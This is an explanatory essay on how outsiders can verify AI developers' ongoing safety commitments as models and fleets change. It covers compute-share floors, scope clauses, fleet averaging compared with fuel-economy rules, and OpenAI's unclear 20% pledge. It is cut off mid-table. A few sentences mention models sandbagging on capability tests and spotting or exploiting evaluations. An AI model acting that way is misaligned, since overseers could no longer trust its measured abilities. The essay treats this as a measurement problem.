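# Verifying ongoing commitments by AI developers as their models and deployed systems change

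## What a standing commitment is and why changing models make it hard to check

AI developers, the companies that train AI models, make public promises about safety. A developer can keep some of these with a single act, such as publishing a document. Others have to hold for years, such as a promise to give safety research a fixed share of the company's computing power, or to keep strong protections around any model that could help someone build a weapon. A promise that must hold continuously, or be met again in every period, is a standing commitment. Standing commitments are hard to check largely because the things they refer to keep changing. Developers retrain and replace their models every few weeks, alter the products that use them, and add computing power.

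A developer might promise, "we will spend at least 20% of our compute on safety". Compute, the computing power used to train, study and run models, is among the easier things to measure. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and how it is divided between training and running models, among the things that outsiders could verify already or in the near future. But nobody can tell whether the developer has kept this promise until someone specifies what counts as safety, which models the promise covers, what period it applies to, what total the 20% is measured against, and who does the counting.

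These choices can greatly change a developer's reported safety share even when its work stays the same. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of the compute report they would like developers to publish. In it, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 4% to other research, 4% to classifiers that detect misuse, 19% to serving customers, and 2% to customer traffic that feeds back into training, while 7% sits idle. If only the other research counts as safety, the safety share is 4%. Counting the classifiers as well raises it to 8%, and leaving customer use and idle compute out of the total raises it to 11%. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes the questions of which activities to count and how to report them as unresolved.

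### Models, deployed systems and fleets

The phrase "our models" is also ambiguous. A model is a trained set of weights, the numbers that determine how an AI turns input into output. Further training produces a new version. People use a deployed system, which is a model together with the instructions, tools, safeguards and settings around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. A developer's fleet is all the models and systems it runs at a given time, including those that only its own staff use.

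An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a system can become more capable while its weights stay the same. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from training after the main training run and from extra compute during use. A test result therefore applies to one version in one configuration, and someone has to show that customers are getting that version and configuration. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* discussed technical ways to prove which version is running, so that an auditor could tell whether the evaluated model is still in service or has been replaced by a modified one for which the results no longer hold.

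### Single acts, floors, ceilings and triggers

Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies agreed in December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Hiring an auditor is a single act, and by January each company will either have done it or not. Only a standing commitment would cover whether the auditor still has useful access two years later.

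A standing commitment can set a floor, which is a minimum that the developer must meet, or a ceiling, which is a maximum that it must not pass. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests two floors that the US government could impose: at least 25% of compute for safety research that the developer publishes, and at least 70% for external inference (running models for outside customers). Together, these floors would also create a ceiling, because they would leave at most 5% of compute for research that makes models more capable. A ceiling can also be set directly. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) uses the example of a 10% cap on compute for AI research and development.

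A trigger is a measured level at which further duties begin. In a 2024 primer, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls promises with triggers "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. Lifland points out that a conditional limit may bind one company and not another, or bind the same company one week and not the next. An outsider who sees a developer operating without the extra protections therefore cannot tell whether it has broken its promise or none of its models has reached the trigger, unless the test results are also open to inspection.

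A ceiling on capability research raises the same measurement problems as a floor on safety research. To show that capability research stayed under 10%, an auditor needs the same list of models, the same total and the same line between safety and capability. The developer's incentive to misclassify differs slightly, because it must file a doubtful experiment as safety for it to count toward the floor, but can file it as anything except capability to keep it from counting toward the ceiling.

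### Three meanings of "minimum evaluated capability"

Promises about what models can do are ambiguous in a further way. "Minimum evaluated capability" can mean three things, and a developer may keep the promise in one sense while breaking it in another.

A standing commitment can set a trigger, a tested capability level above which duties begin. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, quotes an example from OpenAI's policy, which rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A developer can train a model past the trigger without breaking its commitment, as long as it then carries out the duties. Nobody can test directly whether a novice would succeed in making a weapon, so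 evaluators mostly set easier tasks. The Carnegie Endowment's primer suggests starting the duties when results show that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that the model has it.

A standing commitment can also be a minimum score that a deployed system, or its safeguards, must keep. A developer might promise that its filters will stop at least 99% of a set of test requests for help with weapons. The primer describes a similar commitment without a number, under which the developer may deploy a dangerous model only where a determined person "would reliably fail" to get such help from it. Somebody has to turn "reliably" into a number before anyone can test this. A system that passed in March may also fail in April, even if its developer hasn't changed it, because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules.

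It can also mean a minimum set of abilities that the developer must test, regardless of the scores. Policies differ widely in which threats they cover. Of the twelve that METR surveyed in December 2025, six included automated AI research or self-improvement. The policy of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, named only biological threats and cyberattacks, while Google DeepMind's also covered manipulation and misalignment, an AI's tendency to act against its developers' intentions.

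Suppose a developer has promised all three and releases a model that crosses the biology threshold. The model's filters pass their test, but the developer never tested its skill at cyberattacks. The model has reached the trigger and its safeguards meet the minimum, but the developer has broken its promise to test a full set of abilities. A reader would learn almost nothing from a statement that the company "meets its minimum evaluated capability commitment".

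Some commitments set capability ceilings. OpenAI's 2024 policy, for example, allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk after safeguards. A ceiling needs the same tests as a floor, but the incentives reverse. The danger with a floor is that the system is coached to pass, whereas with a ceiling or a trigger the developer gains from a low score. It then matters whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's full ability, and whether the model was sandbagging (performing below its ability). AI Futures Project proposes a ceiling that partly avoids this difficulty, under which developers could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A model's age is easier to check than its ability, but it is a cruder measure of danger.

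### One promise from specification to enforcement

Turning a slogan into a binding promise takes five stages: specification, measurement, reporting, verification and enforcement. The 20% promise can illustrate each one.

*Specification* means deciding exactly what the rule says. A usable rule might require the company to devote at least 20% of the chip-hours it uses each calendar quarter, on all its models including unreleased ones, to research on a published list of safety topics. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The rule counts the compute a company uses because a share of the compute it owns would mean something very different from one company to another. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, while Google and Meta own enormous stocks of chips that serve much besides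 their AI laboratories.

*Measurement* produces the figure. Dean and Larsen propose that each developer keep a database of every job on its chips, recording the hours, chip type, period, person responsible and code or model involved. Staff would then convert the different chips into a common unit and classify the jobs, partly with AI. The conversion matters because chips differ in speed. If safety researchers get 20 of every 100 chip-hours, but on old chips half as fast as the others, their share of the computing power is about 11%.

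*Reporting* lets others see the figure. Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks, with the method, the conversion ratios, an estimate of the error and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research. The error estimate matters when the figure is close to the promised minimum, because a reported 21%, give or take two points, does not settle whether the developer met a 20% floor. Without such a report, outsiders depend on leaks. Fortune (2024) learned from half a dozen people familiar with the work that an OpenAI safety team had never received the compute the company had promised for its research.

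*Verification* means that someone other than the developer finds out whether the report is true. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deals with agreements between states, defines verifiability as the extent to which the parties can determine whether the others are complying, and the definition also works for companies. For compute, Lifland splits the task in two. Auditors must confirm that the chips they can see did what the developer claims, and that there are no chips they cannot see. Even a perfect audit of the visible chips would give the wrong total if a large training run were going on elsewhere.

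*Enforcement* means imposing consequences. Dean and Larsen propose first including the reports in the safety frameworks that California law already requires large developers to publish, and later moving them into financial disclosures or direct regulation, where false figures carry real liability. They expect this liability would make chief executives and boards check their own numbers much more carefully.

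### Four ways a promise loses its meaning without a lie

Suppose that every report is honest. The promise can still wear away.

The fleet that a commitment covers may change. A commitment that names a particular model lapses in practice when the developer retires that model, and one that covers "released models" does not cover models that run only inside the company. Work can also move out of the fleet to another firm's chips. Dean and Larsen identify outside compute and doubtful classification of capability work as ways the figures could be wrong without anyone intending to deceive.

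A fixed amount of compute pledged to safety becomes a smaller share of a developer's total as that total grows. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years, and Epoch AI documents that frontier compute has grown dramatically since then. If a developer's compute grows tenfold, a fifth of the original stock is 2% of the new one. A minimum set as a share of current compute avoids this problem, but a developer can meet it by shrinking its total, for example by having a partner do some of the training. There is still a case for a fixed share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless the research also advances capability.

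A test may become less informative over time. Its questions end up in training data, and a model can then pass from memory. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer might therefore keep a promise to score 90% on a certain test for years after the test has stopped measuring anything of interest.

Finally, the developer may rewrite the commitment. OpenAI's 2024 rule depended on a score assigned after safeguards. The later version that METR quotes depends on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more to the company's judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when the company could not give enough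 assurance about risk. All twelve policies in METR's survey provide for updates, and a policy that nobody could amend would soon refer to obsolete models and useless tests, so revision is not in itself a sign of bad faith. But a commitment does little to bind a developer that can amend it alone at any time.

### How these commitments developed

The promises are recent, and most are voluntary. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made safety commitments to the Biden White House, and eight more followed in September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on how they would test for severe risks and respond to them. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published such a policy.

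Binding duties came next. In September 2025 (Transformer, *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*), California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The European Union's AI Act has a code of practice under which signatories define measurable tiers of risk. How much such laws achieve depends partly on decisions not yet made. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will have effects well beyond the state.

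In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow frontier AI deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page text that promises internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord creates no legal duty, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*; Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

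## Which models a commitment covers and how a fleet is added up

A commitment's scope clause specifies which models it covers. A clause that is sensible when signed may cover almost every model, or almost none, two years later.

### A line tied to the frontier

In the White House commitments of July 2023, promises about particular models cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as examples of that frontier. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, noted that this excluded any system no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently narrow-purpose systems too.

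The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the clause has become very broad, because even small, cheap models now outperform GPT-4. If it means the day of each release, the clause covers only models that are more capable than any other in the industry. A developer that always stayed three months behind the leader would then never release a covered model, however dangerous its models became.

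The eight companies that joined in September 2023 signed a different clause from the July one, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* It covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This includes new models from a developer that is always three months behind the industry's best, but not the cheaper version that a developer releases alongside its best model. Because the clause refers to models the company has produced, whether or not it has released them, a literal reading would let a developer keep its strongest model in-house and release anything weaker without the commitments applying. Neither clause includes a test for whether a model is "overall more powerful", so a model that is slightly worse than the last one at most things and much better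 at virology might not be covered by either.

Wang and colleagues scored sixteen signatories on 30 indicators, and the average score was 53%. They gave each company one score per indicator, which avoids deciding which of its models the promises covered. They also found promises that hardly suited the companies making them. For example, companies that mostly don't develop models pledged to protect model weights.

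It is unclear whether these commitments still apply. According to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. California and the EU now regulate some of those issues. But as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments, so there is no obvious body to decide whether they have lapsed.

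### Compute, revenue, capability or use

A scope clause can select models by their training compute, test results, or amount of use, or by the developer's revenue, rather than by whether they are at the frontier.

Training compute is a practical measure for thresholds because a developer can estimate it before training starts and others can verify it afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes this case, but also explains why a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Compute is usually measured in operations, each of which is one arithmetic step by a chip. The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. At fourfold growth, a developer goes from 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁶ in about 20 months. Meanwhile, better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling compute roughly every nine months.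 After three years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 6 × 10²⁴, and even a threshold of 10²⁵ would not cover the new model.

Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and a revenue test exempts small firms. But because the test measures the company rather than the model, it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, however capable its models are.

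Tested capability is the criterion closest to what people worry about, but a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the commitment applies to it. A capability clause is therefore useful for deciding which models need strong safeguards, but it is a poor way to decide which models need testing.

If a commitment covers models based on how many people use them, its scope reflects how many people each system could affect. That suits everyday harms, but a developer learns the number of users only after release. An internal model used only by fifty AI researchers would barely count.

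I would not choose one of these for every purpose, and lawmakers haven't either.

### What California and the EU cover

California's SB 53 identifies frontier models by training compute and uses revenue to determine which of their developers are large. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer, and it counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

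Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. Deploying a model means giving a third party access to it, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Purely internal use is therefore not deployment, but a large developer's framework must still address the risks of that use. Large developers must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to a state office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

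The EU sorts models into two tiers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Exceptions include models that can only transcribe speech, even if their training took 10²⁴ operations.

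Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the legal test on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model falls into this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The AI Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the guidelines state that the level will change. The EU thus uses a version of the White House's moving frontier, but adds a numerical threshold above which a model is covered by default and the developer must argue for its exclusion. The Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to exclude a model.

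### Hard cases

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, produces a copy that may behave quite differently from the original. If the original developer does the fine-tuning, the EU guidelines treat the result as the same model, because they count everything that developer does to the model after the main training run starts as part of one lifecycle. SB 53 requires a new report if the version is "substantially modified", but the developer sets the criteria for that in its own framework.

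If another company fine-tunes a model, the EU guidelines normally make that company responsible for the modified model only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach that level. Yet fine-tuning can add capabilities with far less compute than the original training took. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have counted a covered model as a new one if it was fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A fixed threshold is simpler to apply, but it can also miss capabilities added with less compute. A developer making a voluntary promise would do better to list every fine-tuned version and decide separately which ones need new tests.

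A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. Suppose the large model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations and the small one 3 × 10²⁴, including the work of generating the outputs. The EU guidelines let the developer leave out the compute that trained the large model, so the small one stays below the 10²⁵ threshold even if it has gained much of the large one's ability. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends counting the larger model's training too. It cites DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out its teacher model. A commitment can avoid this disagreement by covering any model that a developer deliberately trains on a covered model's outputs.

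Some products route each request to one of several models. If a product sends 90% of requests to a model scoring 95 on a safety test and 10% to a cheaper model scoring 60, its average score is 91.5. If the developer then splits requests evenly to save money, the average falls to 77.5, although neither model has changed. The commitment therefore has to cover the product as well as the models behind it. The EU guidelines help only with the models, since they treat a developer's model as being on the market once the developer builds it into a product that is on the market.

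Unreleased models are harder to cover. Under the EU guidelines, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights. A model that only helps researchers design its successor may well not meet either condition, even though half of the published safety frameworks treat automated AI research as a severe risk. SB 53 covers unreleased models better, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, but the public can't see the internal-use summaries.

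A developer may announce that it has retired a model but keep running it for one customer. The EU guidelines sensibly apply duties throughout a model's development, availability and use. A voluntary commitment should likewise define retirement as the date the model processes its last request.

When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download and run, it cannot recall the copies, measure their use or stop people removing the safeguards. SB 53 counts giving others a model to copy or modify as deployment, and the EU's exemptions for open-source models do not extend to those with systemic risk. A commitment can reasonably require the developer to test the model without its outer safeguards before release, and to keep it on its list of covered models indefinitely. Nobody knows how much an open-weight model is used, so a commitment can't sensibly weight it by use.

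### Four ways to add up a fleet

Once the list is settled, someone has to decide how the threshold applies to it. For example, a developer that runs five systems might promise a safety score of at least 80, where the score is the percentage of harmful test requests that a system refuses. The figures in the last column of the table are based on the assumption that users make a million harmful requests a month, spread across the systems in proportion to ordinary use, and that each system refuses them at the same rate as in the test.

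| System | Score | Share of use | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 92 | 50% | 40,000 |
| Search assistant | 88 | 30% | 36,000 |
| Coding agent | 70 | 15% | 45,000 |
| Tutoring app | 95 | 4% | 2,000 |
| Old model kept for a few businesses | 40 | 1% | 6,000 |

If every member of the fleet must reach 80, the developer fails because the old model scores 40 and the coding agent also falls short. The simple average counts each system once and comes to 77, which also fails. The use-weighted average multiplies each score by the system's share of use and adds the results, giving 46 + 26.4 + 10.5 + 3.8 + 0.4 = 87.1, which passes comfortably. A developer total adds up some quantity across the fleet, here 129,000 answered requests, and compares the sum with a fixed limit.

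The simple average is easy to manipulate. If the developer retires the old model, the average rises from 77 to 86.25 and the fleet passes, although no system has improved. The old model's customers may be better off, but if they all move to the chatbot, the number of harmful requests answered falls by only 4%, to 123,800. The developer could also pass without retiring anything, by listing a near-identical copy of the tutoring app as a sixth system, which would bring the average to exactly 80.

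Weighting by use fixes both problems, but the old model then has almost no effect on the score. Weighting by use also assumes that people with bad intentions choose systems the way everyone else does, but somebody who wants help with a weapon will look for the system most likely to give it. If all one million harmful requests went to the old model, it would answer 600,000 of them, and the use-weighted score would still be about 87. The weights also depend on whether the developer counts people, requests or words, since a coding agent with few users may generate an enormous amount of text.

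For harms where one failure could be catastrophic, such as help with a biological weapon, the threshold should therefore apply to every system in the fleet. Even that may be too weak where risks accumulate across systems. If each of five systems has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%, so a commitment that limits the risk from each system should also limit the total.

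Use-weighted averages suit common, limited harms, such as poor medical advice, where the aim is to improve what a typical user gets. But they don't show growth in use. If use of all five systems doubles, the average stays at 87.1 while the number of harmful requests answered rises to 258,000. The developer total is better when the overall burden on society matters, and it is also the natural measure for compute and spending. The simple average seems to suit few harms, if any.

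### The comparison with fuel economy

The US Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026). The standards apply to the average across a car maker's fleet, so a maker can sell vehicles that burn a lot of fuel as long as its others are efficient enough to make up for them.

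The averaging is less obvious than it looks. The formula in the U.S. Code divides the number of cars a maker produced in a model year by a sum, in which each model contributes the number produced divided by its fuel economy:

average = (n₁ + n₂ + …) ÷ (n₁/f₁ + n₂/f₂ + …)

Here n is the number of cars of each model and f is that model's miles per gallon. For one car at 20 miles per gallon and another at 40, the result is 26.7, not the simple average of 30. This is correct if both cars travel equally far, because driving each one 100 miles uses 7.5 gallons for 200 miles in total.

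The same mistake is possible with AI systems. Suppose one system fails once in 10 requests and another once in 1,000, and both are used equally. Averaging 10 and 1,000 gives one failure in 505 requests, but the true combined rate is about one in 20. A commitment should use the average failure rate, converted to requests per failure only at the end.

CAFE also lets makers earn credits for beating the standard. They can use these credits in later years, and until now they could sell them to makers that fell short. The rules set different targets for passenger cars and light trucks. NHTSA, the agency in charge, said this led makers to design some vehicles to count as trucks, according to Financial Express' *US eases fuel economy rules*.

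National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026) reports that NHTSA will move many crossovers, SUVs and minivans from the truck fleet to the car fleet in model year 2030. The agency has lowered the truck standard by 14.4% for that year, partly because the vehicles left in the truck fleet will be able to achieve a different average. Moving vehicles between fleets changes the averages even though the vehicles stay the same, much as retiring the old model changed the average in the AI example.

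The standards are now far weaker. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) took effect on 30 November 2026. National Law Review gives the expected fleet average for model year 2031 as 34.9 miles per gallon, down from 49.3 under the previous rules. The new rule ends trading between makers for credits earned from model year 2028. It also revises the standards for cars already built, as far back as model year 2022. California and others have sued, according to AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026).

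Automakers also no longer pay a fine for missing the standard. In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum civil penalty to zero but left the rest of the statute in place, as Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties* explains. Regulators then told automakers they faced no fines from model year 2022 onwards, according to Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025). Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, had paid $190.7 million in fines for 2019 and 2020.

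CAFE-style averaging works best for AI commitments about resources. A gallon saved in one car offsets a gallon burned in another, and a chip-hour of safety research in March can reasonably make up for one missed in January. But a tutoring app that refuses 95% of harmful requests does not offset an old model that refuses 40%. Buying credits from a more careful developer wouldn't help either, because the dangerous system would still be running.

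Cars are also easier to measure than AI systems. A manufacturer builds a car once, and regulators can count it and assign it a fuel economy figure under a common procedure. A developer can change a deployed system every week, one set of weights can serve ten customers or ten million, and there is no agreed safety score. People who want to do harm may also seek out the least safe model, a problem that fuel economy rules don't face.

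### A register of models and systems

To apply any of these rules, an outsider needs a dated list of what the developer is running. Existing laws require parts of such a list. SB 53 reports must include a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. SB 53 does not require the reports to include the model's parent models, share of use or retirement date. EU documentation covers more about training, including the design, data, compute and energy use, but developers give it to the EU's AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

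A register that made the rules in this section checkable would need roughly these fields:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A fingerprint of the weights (a short code that changes if they do) | Telling one version from the next |
| Parent models, including any whose outputs it trained on, and who modified it | Fine-tuned and distilled models |
| Total training compute, with the method and margin of error | Compute thresholds |
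| Dates of first training, first internal use, first outside access and last request answered | Internal and retired models |
| Who has access: staff, named customers, the public or anyone with the weights | Scope by deployment; open weights |
| Each product that uses it, with its instructions, tools, filters and routing shares | Products that combine several models |
| Use in each period, in a stated unit | Weighted averages and totals |
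| Test results, with the date and the exact configuration tested | Scores |
| The commitments that apply, or the reason why none does | Disputed exclusions |

The EU guidelines accept compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a model listed at 8 × 10²⁴ operations could actually be above the 10²⁵ threshold.

Developers should add new entries to the register and never overwrite old ones. If the old model in the example disappears from the list in June, an auditor needs to see that it was there in May, what it scored, and whether anyone was still using it.

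## Minimum safety spending: what is counted and against what total

Developers' promises about how much they will spend on safety usually set a floor on the safety share:

safety share = safety resources in a period ÷ total resources in the same period

Even when everyone agrees on which work counts as safety, the choice of unit and total can change the answer several times over.

### Dollars, chip-hours and staff

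Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year, $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff. Safety researchers use 5% of the chip-hours, make up 10% of the staff and earn average pay, so safety accounts for 6% of total spending. If the developer has promised a safety share of 8% without naming a unit, it can report the staff figure to show it has kept the promise.

Of these units, only dollars can combine chips, salaries and grants to outside researchers in one total. But a dollar total depends on the price of compute. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its contracted supply, and this typically costs more per unit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). An hour of safety research on those chips would therefore raise safety's share of spending more than the same hour on chips under a long contract. Safety spending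 also excludes sales lost when a developer delays a release for safety, though these losses can be large. Gan notes that Anthropic reports having delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace.

Counting chip-hours avoids the problem of prices but misses work that needs little computing. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute. A minimum set in chip-hours could therefore lead a developer to run large experiments when a few more good researchers would achieve more.

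Staff numbers have the opposite weakness, and it is getting worse because they leave out AI agents. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Chip-hours, by contrast, include the compute these agents run on. Staff numbers also don't show whether researchers have the chips they need.

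Outsiders without these figures sometimes count publications instead. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* objected that what matters is the fraction of work on frontier language models that concerns safety, and that developers publish little of their work on these models. The objection seems right to me, because if a developer publishes its safety research, its safety share will look higher the more capability research it keeps secret.

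Chip-hours adjusted for chip speed are probably the best unit for a minimum on safety compute. A developer could also report its safety staff and spending in dollars, so that readers would notice if it was meeting the minimum by running wasteful experiments while its safety team shrank.

### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI pledged 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. In May 2024 it disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members.

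A few days later, Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported in Fortune that the team never got this compute. According to his anonymous sources, OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far below the promised level. They said researchers could also ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned this team down. Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

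OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, had just resigned and written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied, thanking him for his work and saying that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise, because according to one of the sources, nobody ever gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute coming in the fourth year. The table shows what each reading would require if OpenAI's compute in July 2023 could supply 100 units of work a year.

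| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

A promise of 20% every year commits four times as much compute as either of the others. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute to the last year, a team that received 2 units in its first year was on schedule, and nobody could use the compute figures to show a breach before July 2027.

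The announcement also left unclear who would receive the compute. The people who spoke to Kahn treated it as the team's allocation, but the announcement could also mean work on the problem anywhere in the company. In August 2024, after the team no longer existed, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. Under that wording, OpenAI could count work on safeguards for its existing products. The team's former members could describe what their team received, but they may not have known how much compute the whole company gave to safety.

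Even "secured" compute can mean either what a developer has contracted for or what it already uses, because developers sign contracts years before they use the compute. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, at $900.9 billion, a fifth of which is about $180 billion. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a fifth of a year's spending is about $3.6 billion.

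OpenAI could have prevented most of this confusion by adding a sentence to its announcement stating how many chip-hours it would provide each quarter and to whom.

### A share, a fixed amount or an indexed amount

OpenAI also tied its promise to the compute it had in July 2023, so how quickly the safety share shrinks depends on how fast the company grows. If 20% of the original stock works on safety all the time, the formula is:

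share after *t* years = 20% ÷ 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *d* is the number of years compute takes to double. If compute doubles every year, the total is 16 times as large after four years, and the safety share is 1.25%. If it doubles every six months, the total is 256 times as large and the safety share is about 0.08%.

Growth that fast is possible, at least for a while. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, doubling every six months by Gan's calculation. He treats this as a fast case because Anthropic was growing faster than most developers and because spending is not the same as physical compute.

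A developer could instead promise a share of its current compute, or an indexed amount, which rises at a rate agreed in advance. The next table compares both with a fixed amount for a developer whose compute starts at 100 units and doubles every year. The indexed amount grows by 50% a year. Each cell shows the compute for safety, followed by its share of the total.

| Years since the promise | Total compute | Fixed amount | Indexed amount | Share of current compute |
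|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| 1 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 30 (15%) | 40 (20%) |
| 2 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 45 (11%) | 80 (20%) |
| 3 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 68 (8%) | 160 (20%) |
| 4 | 1,600 | 20 (1.25%) | 101 (6%) | 320 (20%) |

A fixed amount is the easiest to check, because an auditor needs to measure only the safety work. It also protects safety research if the developer has to cut its total compute. If the total fell from 100 units to 50, a 20% share would fall from 20 units to 10, while a fixed 20 would stay at 20. But a fixed amount suits a growing company only if the need for safety research doesn't grow with its models. That seems unlikely when researchers have to run their experiments on the newest and largest models.

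An indexed amount gives researchers a budget they can plan around, but somebody has to guess the growth rate. The 50% in the table was too low, and by the fourth year the share had fallen by more than two thirds. If the guess is too high, the developer may have to cut other work sharply or ask to change the promise.

A commitment to devote a share of current compute to safety needs no forecast, but someone must measure everything the developer runs. The total must also cover the same period as the safety work. Suppose a developer commits 20% of its compute for the year but calculates that amount from its January level. If its compute doubles steadily during the year, the average is about 144% of the January level, so safety work receives only about 14% of the year's compute.

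I would require the larger of two of these, a share of current compute or a fixed amount. The share would keep pace with growth, and the fixed amount would stop the developer from cutting safety research whenever its total compute shrank.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

The registration statement Anthropic filed for its share offering in October 2026 gives an unusually detailed public account of a developer's compute spending. Tom's Hardware used it to break down that spending by use for the first half of the year, with its own estimates for free access and for training, research and internal use.

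| Use of compute, first half of 2026 | Cost | Share of total |
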